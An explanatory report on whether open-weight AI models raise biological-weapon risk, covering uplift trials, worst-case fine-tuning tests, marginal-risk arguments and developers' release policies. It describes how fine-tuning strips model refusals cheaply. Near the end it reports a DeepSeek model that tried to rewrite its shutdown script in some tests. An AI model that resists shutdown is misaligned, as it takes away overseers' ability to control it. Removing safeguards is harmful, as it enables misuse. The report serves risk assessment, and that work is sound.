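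Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model materially helps novices goes further than the trial supports. The trial had no group without a model, so nobody knows how the participants would have done with only a search engine. The average and the median are also less informative than usual, because one successful attacker could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Ten people are too few to tell whether the participant who scored 56 was unusually able or lucky, or whether K3 helps a small minority of novices a great deal. Beam's lower score could also be partly due to its more frequent refusals rather than a lack of ability.

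### Why the tests and the trials disagree

Models score above experts on written tests and help novices considerably with problems on a computer, yet the laboratory trial found little or no improvement. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the two 2026 trials and infers that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Part of the difference in results may be noise, because so few people finished the laboratory tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes finishing the core tasks as its most demanding measure and reports a positive trend in the results as a whole.

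The laboratory trial gives mixed evidence on whether tacit skill explains the rest. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because videos show how to handle cells. But growing cells depends heavily on tacit skill, and more than half of the people without models managed it, well above what the researchers had expected. That supports Jia and colleagues' view that beginners can pick up basic techniques quickly, though the low completion rate for the whole sequence is a reason not to read too much into it.

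Another explanation is that novices are poor at using models. Experts write test questions in precise technical language, but a beginner may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could interpret images. But people who used the models more did not do significantly better in the cell-growing task, so more practice with prompts may not have been enough.

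The models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues from SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the trial's transcripts and notebooks for the DNA task. Participants had to choose the right pieces from a set before assembling them. Choosing requires only analysis, so a model should be able to help. The original study counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had also requested wrong ones, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones.

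By the new count, only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked. That raises the apparent success rate of the hands-on step from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). Some of what looked like a lack of manual skill was therefore a failure of analysis. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

This is the strongest reason to expect a new trial to find more uplift, and it limits how far a developer in late 2026 can rely on the old one. But nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Correcting the advice might not produce a large effect, since more than half of the people with a workable approach still failed. *BenchBench-Cloning* also shows that cloning plans from the best current model still contain serious errors.

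Automation could reduce the need for manual skill. In one part of *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents in biology, a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA correctly in all three trial runs. The model first needed to see the error messages from its failed drafts. Three runs of one routine procedure are a small sample, and a person still needs access to the robot. But the robot followed the model's instructions, so in this case the model's ability on a computer carried over to the physical result.

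The laboratory trial also left out difficulties that a real attacker would face with or without a model. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. However, the trial included only novices. A trained scientist from a neighbouring field, such as the graduate researcher described earlier, already has many of the manual skills and is better able to recognise a wrong answer. Models might help such a person more, which novice trials cannot measure.

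Even a reliable uplift figure would not translate directly into a level of risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgement, but it suggests they thought other obstacles would stop many of the additional people able to do the lab work. Subject experts and people with strong forecasting records overestimated how many participants in the completed trial would finish the core tasks: they predicted 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group.

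### How two developers used the evidence

Anthropic had to decide in 2025 which safeguards Claude Opus 4 needed, before results from either of the large trials were available. It ran trials in which people tried to plan the acquisition of a biological weapon. Participants with Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as those without it, and participants with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did 1.70 times as well. Zhang and colleagues say this uplift contributed to Anthropic's decision to place Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter tier in the company's safety policy. That tier adds filters against help with such weapons and stronger protection against theft of the weights.

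The evidence was limited. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier uplift studies as extremely small, some with 8 to 10 participants. Planning is also the stage where models help most easily. But Anthropic, like the other companies that added safeguards that year, did not need to show that its model could enable an attack before adding them. A company that keeps its weights private can add safeguards on weak evidence and relax them later if they prove unnecessary.

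Reflection AI applied a different standard to Beam. It rated the biological risk as "Limited", mainly because Beam's abilities were within the range of existing open models, and also cited real-world barriers to misuse. Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 is a sensible way to test whether Beam adds to the risk from K3, but it cannot show whether K3's weights were safe to publish. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

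## Testing the weights with safeguards removed

Reflection AI tested Beam and its rivals as their developers released them, but people who download a model can change it before using it. The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Z.AI, the maker of the GLM models. The framework recommends judging open weights by what a well-resourced actor could extract from them through fine-tuning.

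The framework sorts potential misusers into four groups: ordinary users who depend on other people's tools, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the model developer's. Most potential misusers have few resources, but the framework focuses on the top group because less capable groups can use what more capable ones publish. For example, a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. This argument is strongest for changes that somebody wants to share, such as removing refusals. A state weapons programme that trained a model further for its own purposes would probably keep the result secret.

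### Why refusals do not settle the matter

A model that refuses to answer a question may still be able to answer it, so a low test score can reflect refusals rather than ignorance. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from OpenAI's tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The model scored 0% on a set of long written questions about creating biological threats because it refused them. The team then trained a copy further, which removed the refusals and also made it better at biology. The copy scored above the approximate expert level of 20%.

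Gopal and colleagues put the cost of removing refusals at about $200 in 2023, and later estimates are lower. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, found that attackers can undo the best defences within dozens of steps of further training, where a step is one small adjustment to the weights. Researchers who design defences often report that their defences withstand thousands of steps, but when other teams attack them, the best last only several hundred. Even thousands of steps may take just minutes and cost tens of dollars. People have already published thousands of text models with their safeguards disabled.

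A model can lose its refusals without losing its other abilities. OpenAI's team brought the refusal rate of gpt-oss close to zero while preserving its score on a general test of advanced science questions. Users also sometimes weaken refusals by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless data.

Some researchers have tried to remove the dangerous knowledge itself from finished models. Casper and colleagues report that further training usually brings it back, and that the more durable methods tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data seems to work better, but a developer has to do that before training the model. For a finished model, the remaining option is to test what it can do without its refusals.

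### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

A worst-case fine-tuning test starts with an assumption about the attacker. Wallace and colleagues assumed a technically skilled group that could collect specialist data and spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but could not build a model of similar quality from scratch. An attacker who could build one would gain little from the published weights.

Money alone might not stop such a group from building its own model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports 2.1 million hours of training on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum, although it leaves out salaries and failed experiments. The assumed attacker therefore differs from OpenAI mainly in expertise and data.

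Next, the developer trains the model for the harmful domain. OpenAI used its most effective in-house training methods, so the simulated attacker had better methods than most real attackers would have. The training material combined public biology questions, data prepared with experts, and exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The team added those exercises because early versions of the model were furthest behind human experts at that task. The team also trained the model to search the web, since earlier OpenAI research had found that web search substantially raised scores on biological tests. It trained a separate copy on hacking challenges.

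The developer then compares the result with other models and with people. OpenAI used three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and a version of its closed model o3 without refusals. The o3 version represented what an attacker might get from a closed model by evading its safeguards. The table shows the results of OpenAI's four main biology tests.

| Test | Expert level | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the open models |
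|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA, on errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert, 54% for the higher benchmark | Below both | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
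| TroubleshootingBench, on errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong individual | Below | Clearly better than all three |

Wallace and colleagues put the fine-tuned model one point ahead of o3 on the tacit knowledge test and behind it on the other three. OpenAI's model card puts o3 first on tacit knowledge, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* likewise reports a 1.2-point lead for o3. The model card's results are for the release version, while Wallace and colleagues tested a slightly earlier one, which may explain the difference. In either case, the two models were about equal on that test.

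SecureBio ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. SecureBio also tried longer tasks and manual probing, and concluded that the model was less reliable than o3 overall.

The hacking copy improved very little. Its gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and every model scored zero on simulated network attacks unless it received hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove.

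In biology, by contrast, Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the browsing tool and the removal of refusals. That makes the assumed seven-figure budget less reassuring, because removing refusals costs little and the published model could already use a browser. A much poorer attacker could probably get much of the same improvement.

### The release decision and its reviewers

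OpenAI asked whether fine-tuning could raise the model to "High" capability, the level at which its safety policy requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches this level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It answered no to both and published the weights on 5 August 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, with a separate usage policy.

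The first answer depended heavily on o3, which OpenAI had already rated below High. A model that was generally weaker than o3 should also be below High, but this reasoning is only as reliable as the rating of o3. METR (2025), which reviewed the test, noted that o3 had already exceeded the expert level on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which has only 108 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about nine points in either direction. An irreversible decision therefore depended heavily on one test with this much uncertainty. OpenAI was also close to its own threshold by then, having treated its ChatGPT Agent as High in July.

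The three outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. It added training data on laboratory mistakes, introduced TroubleshootingBench and reported refusals separately from wrong answers. The review probably made the test harder for the model to pass.

METR's main unresolved criticism concerns the definition of High. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss did worse than o3 on most tests, but they cannot tell how far either model was from the threshold for High.

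The review was also limited. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before METR could publish. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to a confidential draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea, so its involvement was not an endorsement of the release.

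The comparison behind OpenAI's second answer, about advancing open models, changed during the tests. The company first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which SecureBio found to be generally weaker than the fine-tuned model. Then Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, and OpenAI found them competitive with the fine-tuned model. The marginal risk of gpt-oss therefore fell even though gpt-oss had not changed.

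This comparison was uneven because OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open models or give them the same tools. It probably underestimated what an attacker could get from those models, and so overestimated the marginal risk of gpt-oss. That error is on the cautious side, but the study did not measure how dangerous the existing open models could become.

### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

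As of March 2026, gpt-oss was still the only frontier open-weight model with a reported test of this kind before release, according to Casper and colleagues. Thinking Machines, which credits OpenAI's approach, ran its own test on Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights. The company released Inkling on 15 July under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026). Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the weights of a smaller version would follow once the company finished testing it. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) dates that release to 30 July.

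The company's internal tests covered dangerous knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, the ability to apply that knowledge in realistic settings, and a broader range of misuse. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI examined chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, and Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage by the model. Only FAR.AI's work dealt with biological weapons, so having four testers does not necessarily mean that this risk received more scrutiny than OpenAI arranged.

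For the fine-tuning study, Thinking Machines trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then repeated its tests on dangerous subjects. It found that the altered versions provided no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open models. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what those existing models already posed.

The published account is much less detailed than OpenAI's. It gives no scores from the fine-tuning study and no budget or skill level for the assumed attacker. It describes training the models to comply, but not training them to become better at biology. The study therefore shows what the models could do once they stopped refusing, but gives little evidence of what a specialist team could add. If Inkling resembles gpt-oss, biology training might not have changed the result much, since most of the biological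 improvement in OpenAI's test came from other changes, though that evidence comes from only one model.

The Inkling model card does report scores for the original model's safeguards. On the adversarial part of the FORTRESS safety test, Inkling scored 78.0%, compared with 36.0% for the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96.0% for the closed Claude Fable 5. These figures are useful to a business choosing a model for its customers, but much less useful for deciding whether to publish weights.

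Thinking Machines also relied on comparison with other open models and stated no absolute limit like OpenAI's High level. It recognised part of the problem, writing that staying within the existing range of dangerous abilities was "important but not sufficient", and considered whether Inkling was easier to use for harm in other ways. For example, Inkling accepts images, whereas OpenAI had counted the text-only design of gpt-oss as a limit on its usefulness in laboratories.

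### What the 2026 framework would add

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats testing under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before an open release. It also recommends that developers consider other ways of changing a model, such as compressing it or merging it with another, and give auditors full access to the weights. METR's review of gpt-oss, by contrast, relied on documents, transcripts and a meeting with the researchers.

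Under the framework, a developer should fully release a model only if the risk is broadly acceptable for both the original and maliciously altered versions. The developer should repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, training methods, architecture, tool use or form of release. Retesting would prevent the developer from relying on an old assessment when it publishes an updated model under a familiar name.

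The framework bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. Models that exceed the closed frontier need the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while those well below it need only simplified tests. This saves effort on harmless models but could miss dangerous ones, because as closed models improve, a model could be well below them and still give a novice serious help. The framework also leaves the final threshold to holistic judgement, so two developers could follow it carefully and reach different decisions about the same results.

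### How the tests can mislead

A worst-case test can underestimate a model if the testers do not draw out its full ability, a task researchers call elicitation. Infosecurity Magazine quoted Wallace describing the gpt-oss study as a rough "upper bound" on possible harm. The paper is more cautious, acknowledging that the training sets were fairly small, the tools were basic, and further training on biological documents might have helped more than the method OpenAI used. The team tried one easy improvement, having the model answer the same biology question many times and taking the most common answer, but it made no difference. Many other possible improvements were not tested.

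Casper and colleagues add that the results of such tests depend on technical settings, and that safeguards which survive one kind of attack often fail against another. A successful attack shows that a dangerous ability is present, but testers may fail to find one only because they chose the wrong method. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who makes the same point about safety tests in general. A developer should therefore leave a margin between the highest score it obtained and the level it considers unacceptable.

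Fine-tuning after release can also go beyond anything the developer tried. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains a model extensively for legitimate research and publishes the improved weights, which other people then train further. OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker excluded this case. People are likely to attempt it, because adapting models to specialist work is one of the main reasons for publishing weights. By March 2026 people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month.

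A model can also become more useful when people combine it with other tools. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model trained without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers supplied a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. OpenAI tested part of this problem by giving gpt-oss a web browser, but did not test it with specialised biology software or in a system of several models working together. The robot experiment in *ABC-Bench* suggests that better tools may appear long after the weights are released.

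Finally, the models used for comparison become more dangerous over time. Suppose a score of 70 on some biological test is unacceptable, and the best open model scores 55. If developers treat each three-point increase as a small marginal risk and release the model, the fifth release reaches 70. The numbers are invented, but Wallace and colleagues warn about this kind of progression. Under the framework, developers should review the cumulative trend as well as each release.

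OpenAI's High threshold could in principle stop such a series, because it does not depend on what other companies have published. The comparisons for Inkling and Beam have no equivalent limit. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High if progress continued. Once one did, a developer that tested only for marginal risk could approve every later model that was no more dangerous.

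## Deciding whether the weights can be released at all

A developer can't decide whether to publish a model from test results alone. It also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and whether to judge that risk against other available models or a fixed limit. OpenAI used both standards for gpt-oss, while Thinking Machines and Reflection AI relied mainly on comparison with other models.

### Marginal risk as a decision rule

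In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues set out an influential version of the comparison in six steps. An assessor names a specific threat, estimates the risk without open models, describes the existing defences, gathers evidence of the risk that open models add, considers how easily society could defend against that added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. For biological weapons, the risk without open models includes what people can learn from textbooks and search engines, and the defences include screening by companies that make DNA to order. They applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse and found that many of the studies were incomplete.

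The NTIA adopted the same idea in its July 2024 report to the US government. It concluded that the evidence at the time did not justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

As a decision rule, this can be written simply. Let R(S) be the expected harm per year when S is the set of models that people can get. The marginal risk of publishing a new model m is then

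marginal risk = R(S plus m) − R(S)

and the developer publishes if the benefits of the release are greater. The rule correctly ignores harm that would happen anyway. It would be pointless to withhold a model that tells people nothing they could not learn from one already on Hugging Face.

But each release becomes part of S for the next decision. If twenty successive releases each add 5,000 expected deaths a year, together they add 100,000, yet each developer can truthfully say that its own model added little. Society should not accept that total gradually if it would have rejected it as a single decision.

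The rule's result also depends on who publishes first. When two developers have equally capable models, the first to publish adds nearly all the risk and the second adds almost none. If each expects the other to publish soon, both can calculate that their own release adds little marginal risk, and both may publish. This expectation is realistic, because *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI and US national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable systems with open weights. A fairer calculation would count the harm a developer's release does in the months before a rival would have published anyway. That harm could still be large.

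An open model that only matches the best closed models in biology could still add a great deal of risk. The developer of a closed model can filter requests and cut off customers, so someone who wants to misuse it cannot reliably get the same help they would get from an open model.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Closed models have usually reached a given level of ability first, which gives some warning of what open models will soon be able to do. In August 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, put the best open model about six months behind the closed frontier and said the gap had held for several years. Amodei gave a similar figure for China, whose developers make the best open models, in his July statement for Anthropic. He thinks distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can bring these developers within a few months of the US frontier.

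In some comparisons, the gap between open and closed models is even smaller. Kimi K3.1 Pro came within three points of the best closed model on a general index in October, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* treats the capability gap as closed.

These judgements are all about general ability, and the gap in biology could be wider or narrower. OpenAI released gpt-oss less than four months after o3, and o3 still did better on most of the company's main biology tests.

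Six months is long enough for some precautions. Software companies can use the closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers have an open equivalent. Researchers could run a laboratory trial with novices using the closed model, although in Active Site's trial the sessions alone took about three months. Six months is far too short to prepare for a pandemic. Amodei says defending against an engineered virus would take several years even in the best case, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines.

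The gap also suggests the decision is already overdue. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. With a six-month gap, open models would have reached about the same general level in November 2025, and developers have since released several stronger open models. It is still unclear whether any of them would significantly help a novice in a laboratory, because the only large laboratory trial used mid-2025 models and found no clear effect.

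### Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated the harm from openly releasing models that can significantly help amateurs, such as people with an undergraduate science degree, to make biological weapons. He estimated that release would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only closed models had this ability and their developers guarded them well.

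"In expectation" means averaged over everything that might happen. Greenblatt expected that most years would pass without a disaster and that a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people, would account for most of the harm. The annual probability that this implies is

100,000 ÷ 30,000,000 ≈ 0.33%

or one such pandemic in about 300 years. However, he described the added probability only as "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. At exactly 0.1%, the expected toll would be 30,000 deaths, less than a third of his headline figure.

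The two figures are consistent if "somewhat more" means about three times as much. Otherwise, the average pandemic would have to be worse than COVID-19. With a 0.1% chance each year, it would have to kill 100 million people to average 100,000 deaths a year. Greenblatt does say the possible death tolls are heavy-tailed, meaning a few extremely large events contribute much of the average. He also suggests that one widely reported attack might inspire others. He calls the estimate very uncertain because it depends on how many moderately competent people want to cause mass death, which nobody knows.

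The figure still gives a sense of the stakes. Valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million, Greenblatt put the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubted that publishing the weights, rather than selling access to the same model, could bring ordinary economic benefits that large, since they would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1%.

His estimate applies to the arrival of this ability in open models, so it can't be counted again for every later release. On these figures, a developer that publishes the first such model six months before a rival would have is responsible for about 50,000 expected deaths, while one that publishes an equally capable model a week after the rival is responsible for very few.

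Under the first set of invented values in the earlier formula, a non-commercial licence would prevent about 7% of misuse, leaving 93,000 of the 100,000 deaths. The more favourable result, 50%, might be closer to the truth for the first model of its kind, which would have fewer substitutes, but 50,000 deaths would still remain. Both calculations assume that the licence stops dangerous attempts as often as hopeless ones. It probably stops dangerous attempts less often, because a skilled group is less likely to need a hosting provider.

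### Why Greenblatt might still accept release

Greenblatt still thought releasing such models was probably beneficial on balance, because he was more worried about AI systems taking control from humans. He put the chance of this at roughly 30%, and expected AI to kill perhaps 20% of people through takeover and other causes. Open weights could reduce the risk of takeover by letting outside researchers retrain models and study how they work internally, and by making the public more aware of what AI can do.

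His conclusion depends on the size of the expected loss, which at 20% of a world population of about 8 billion is 1.6 billion deaths. If a year of open release caused 100,000 deaths, it would have to prevent one in 16,000 of those expected deaths to break even. For a reader whose expected loss from AI is 0.1% of people, or 8 million deaths, it would have to prevent one in 80. The disagreement is therefore much more about AI takeover than about biology.

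An effect of one part in 16,000 is also far too small to measure, and it might have the opposite sign. Greenblatt acknowledged that open weights help outside developers make AI more capable, which he considered probably harmful. If that harm slightly outweighed the benefit of the safety research, the release would increase both dangers.

Safety research may also make little use of the largest open models. In 2025, critics of the argument said that researchers had barely used the full weights of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and mostly worked with models of 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. If so, developers could publish small models and withhold large ones without hindering research much. They could also leave virology out of a small model's training data without losing many customers. The counterargument is that larger models will become more useful to researchers as the tools for handling them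 improve.

A non-commercial licence looks somewhat better on Greenblatt's reasoning than on most others. The benefit he cares about comes largely from research, which the licence permits, so the licence might prevent a little misuse while keeping most of that benefit. But most of the deaths would still happen, and Greenblatt noted that closed developers could provide much of the benefit by giving safety researchers better access.

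His conclusion applies only to models within a certain range of ability. He thought open release would probably become harmful once models could survive and copy themselves without human help, or could significantly speed up AI research (perhaps making progress in algorithms 1.5 times faster). He was less certain about models that could speed up the development of new biological weapons, but expected releasing them to be much riskier. He also opposed releases that would reveal major unpublished advances in how to build AI. He might favour releasing even very capable models if researchers largely solved the problem of keeping AI under human control.

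Developers should be careful about taking this as permission. Greenblatt did not endorse release, and said a company publishing such a model would be acting unilaterally and aggressively unless an impartial and legitimate third party had made the decision. He was mainly advising people who worry about AI takeover not to campaign against open weights. He also thought any company publishing such models should at least remove virology from the training data, test the models properly and support stricter screening of DNA orders.

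### Waiting for a small disaster

Alexander gives similar advice in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, but for a political reason. He observes that the public resists paying to prevent a disaster but reacts strongly once a small one has happened. Campaigners should therefore press for early action only when waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. He thinks this is true of AI takeover, because a capable AI would hide its intentions until it could win, but not of hacking, because governments would act long before the damage became unbearable.

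Alexander is less comfortable about bioterrorism but puts it in the same category as hacking. The median number of deaths in the non-state incidents on Wikipedia's list is zero, and most of the classic agents cannot spread widely from person to person. He expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An early AI-assisted attack might then kill two people instead of one, and governments would respond by banning the models.

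The median of zero deaths is consistent with Greenblatt's estimate. If a pandemic has a 0.33% chance of happening each year, the typical year and the typical attack will have no deaths, but the average will still be 100,000 deaths a year. The history of failed attacks is better evidence that most attackers are incompetent than that the worst case is unlikely.

Alexander names the strongest counterargument himself. Attacks are so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that nobody might attempt one during the interval between a small improvement and a huge one. This can be put into a formula. If recognisable AI-assisted attacks happen at an average rate of λ per year, and the interval lasts T years, the chance of getting no warning is

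e^(−λT)

With one attack every two years (λ = 0.5) and an interval of one year, there would be no warning in about 61% of cases. With three attacks a year, that falls to about 5%. These rates are invented, but they show that the disagreement depends on how often attacks happen. Alexander expects AI to make attacks deadlier and more frequent, which would raise λ, and thinks hacking alone would alarm governments enough.

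For an attack to serve as a warning, investigators also have to learn that AI was involved. They might never find out, because a person who runs a downloaded model leaves no record with the developer. If they found out in only three cases out of ten, an average of three attacks a year would give only 0.9 recognised warnings a year, and the chance of a year with no warning would rise from 5% to about 41%.

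A ban introduced after the first attack would not recall models already published, so the public would keep whatever abilities the best open model had by then. Alexander's approach is safe only if that model can still do only limited harm, and a developer about to publish a much more capable one cannot assume this. His essay is about whether activists should seek a ban, not whether a company should release a particular model.

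### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

NVIDIA's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026) presents the case for release made by companies that build and use open models. Its signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. They reply that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use to detect and simulate attacks, and that many teams examining an open model will find more of its faults. They add that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that a few closed providers would be single points of failure.

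These arguments are mostly about cybersecurity, where they have some support. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, which signed the letter, used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

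The letter does not mention biological weapons, and its reasoning applies poorly to them. A defender who finds a flaw in software can release a fix within days. Amodei replies in the Anthropic statement that biology may strongly favour attackers, because a sufficiently capable model might help people turn pandemic viruses into weapons quickly and with widely available materials. Open models can also help people design vaccines, but somebody still has to test, manufacture and distribute those vaccines.

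Amodei treats this as a worry that testing should examine before release. He wants safety tests to be mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, but not for less capable ones such as those from start-ups and universities. He also mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training, which may make open models safer. He heads a company that sells closed models, so he has a commercial interest in the question, as the letter's signatories do. But the rule would also apply to Anthropic's models.

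Amodei says testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons risks out of self-interest. There is little sign of this yet. Tech Policy Press's *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials evidently did not consider the risk unacceptable. In the United States, according to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary review of frontier models covers cyber risks from certain closed models and has reportedly left out open ones so far.

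### Whether uncertainty justifies withholding

In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), policy researcher Ben Brooks objected to withholding the weights of the most capable models. He noted that OpenAI approved gpt-oss for release partly because it was less capable than the best closed models, and released GPT-5 two days after it, while Meta was citing new safety concerns as a reason to withhold its best models. He feared that keeping the best models closed would become normal and leave everyone renting essential technology from a few firms.

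Brooks would permit powerful open models by default and have governments restrict them only if there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. He considers confidence in the evidence when assessing risk, so he would give a frightening but speculative estimate less weight than a well-established one. He also emphasises defences outside the model, such as controls by companies that sell synthetic DNA. In August 2025 he judged that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Trials published since then do not settle whether this is true for novices in a laboratory, but it is not true for biology problems on a computer, where models helped considerably.

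His standard of proof is harder to defend for rare catastrophes. The same problem affects the open letter, whose signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". If Greenblatt's figure is right, there is about a 97% chance that a decade would pass without a major AI-assisted pandemic, yet the expected toll over that decade would be a million deaths. Experience alone would therefore almost never provide the evidence in time. Tests and trials can provide some of it, but they measure ability, not the number of willing attackers.

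A developer that wrongly withholds a model can still publish it six months later, but it cannot take back a model it has already published. Brooks could fairly answer that uncertainty never ends, so a temporary delay may become permanent, and that businesses, researchers and public agencies go without the model's benefits in the meantime. A developer can partly meet this objection by stating in advance what evidence would lead it to publish.

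Brooks and Amodei agree on more than their titles and employers suggest. Brooks accepts that governments could, if necessary, require frontier developers to get an outside evaluation, share the findings with the US or UK government institutes that test AI, and document their reasons for releasing a model. Neither specifies an evaluation result that should stop a developer from releasing the weights.

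### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek published its answer to this question on 3 December 2026, in a 12-page summary of its risk policy. A year earlier, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, the company had released the open weights of its V3.2 model, apparently without testing it for safety first. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reported on 4 December that DeepSeek had removed the summary from its website, but gave no reason. This account is based on press reports of the text.

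The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a candidate model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models. It sets the level separately for each area because a model that is mediocre overall could still be the best available at something dangerous.

| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
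|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Red-line analysis, safeguards, testing without external filters, consideration of staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the closed frontier | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

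DeepSeek takes its red lines, the levels of risk it considers intolerable, from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The framework defines them by where someone uses the model, who poses the threat and which abilities make the harm possible. An earlier version also had "yellow lines", which the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes as early warning indicators.

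DeepSeek approves open weights separately from its website and API, because the filters on its servers are not included in a download. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a DeepSeek model tested by Concordia AI in November tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down in 40% of cases without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them. That result concerns loss of control, and the safeguards could make a larger or smaller difference for biology.

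Before publishing weights, DeepSeek will therefore repeat its tests with the external filters off. As described in the press, this test is weaker than the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. Turning off a server's filters leaves the model's trained refusals in place, and none of the press reports mentions fine-tuning the model to remove those refusals or to improve its harmful abilities.

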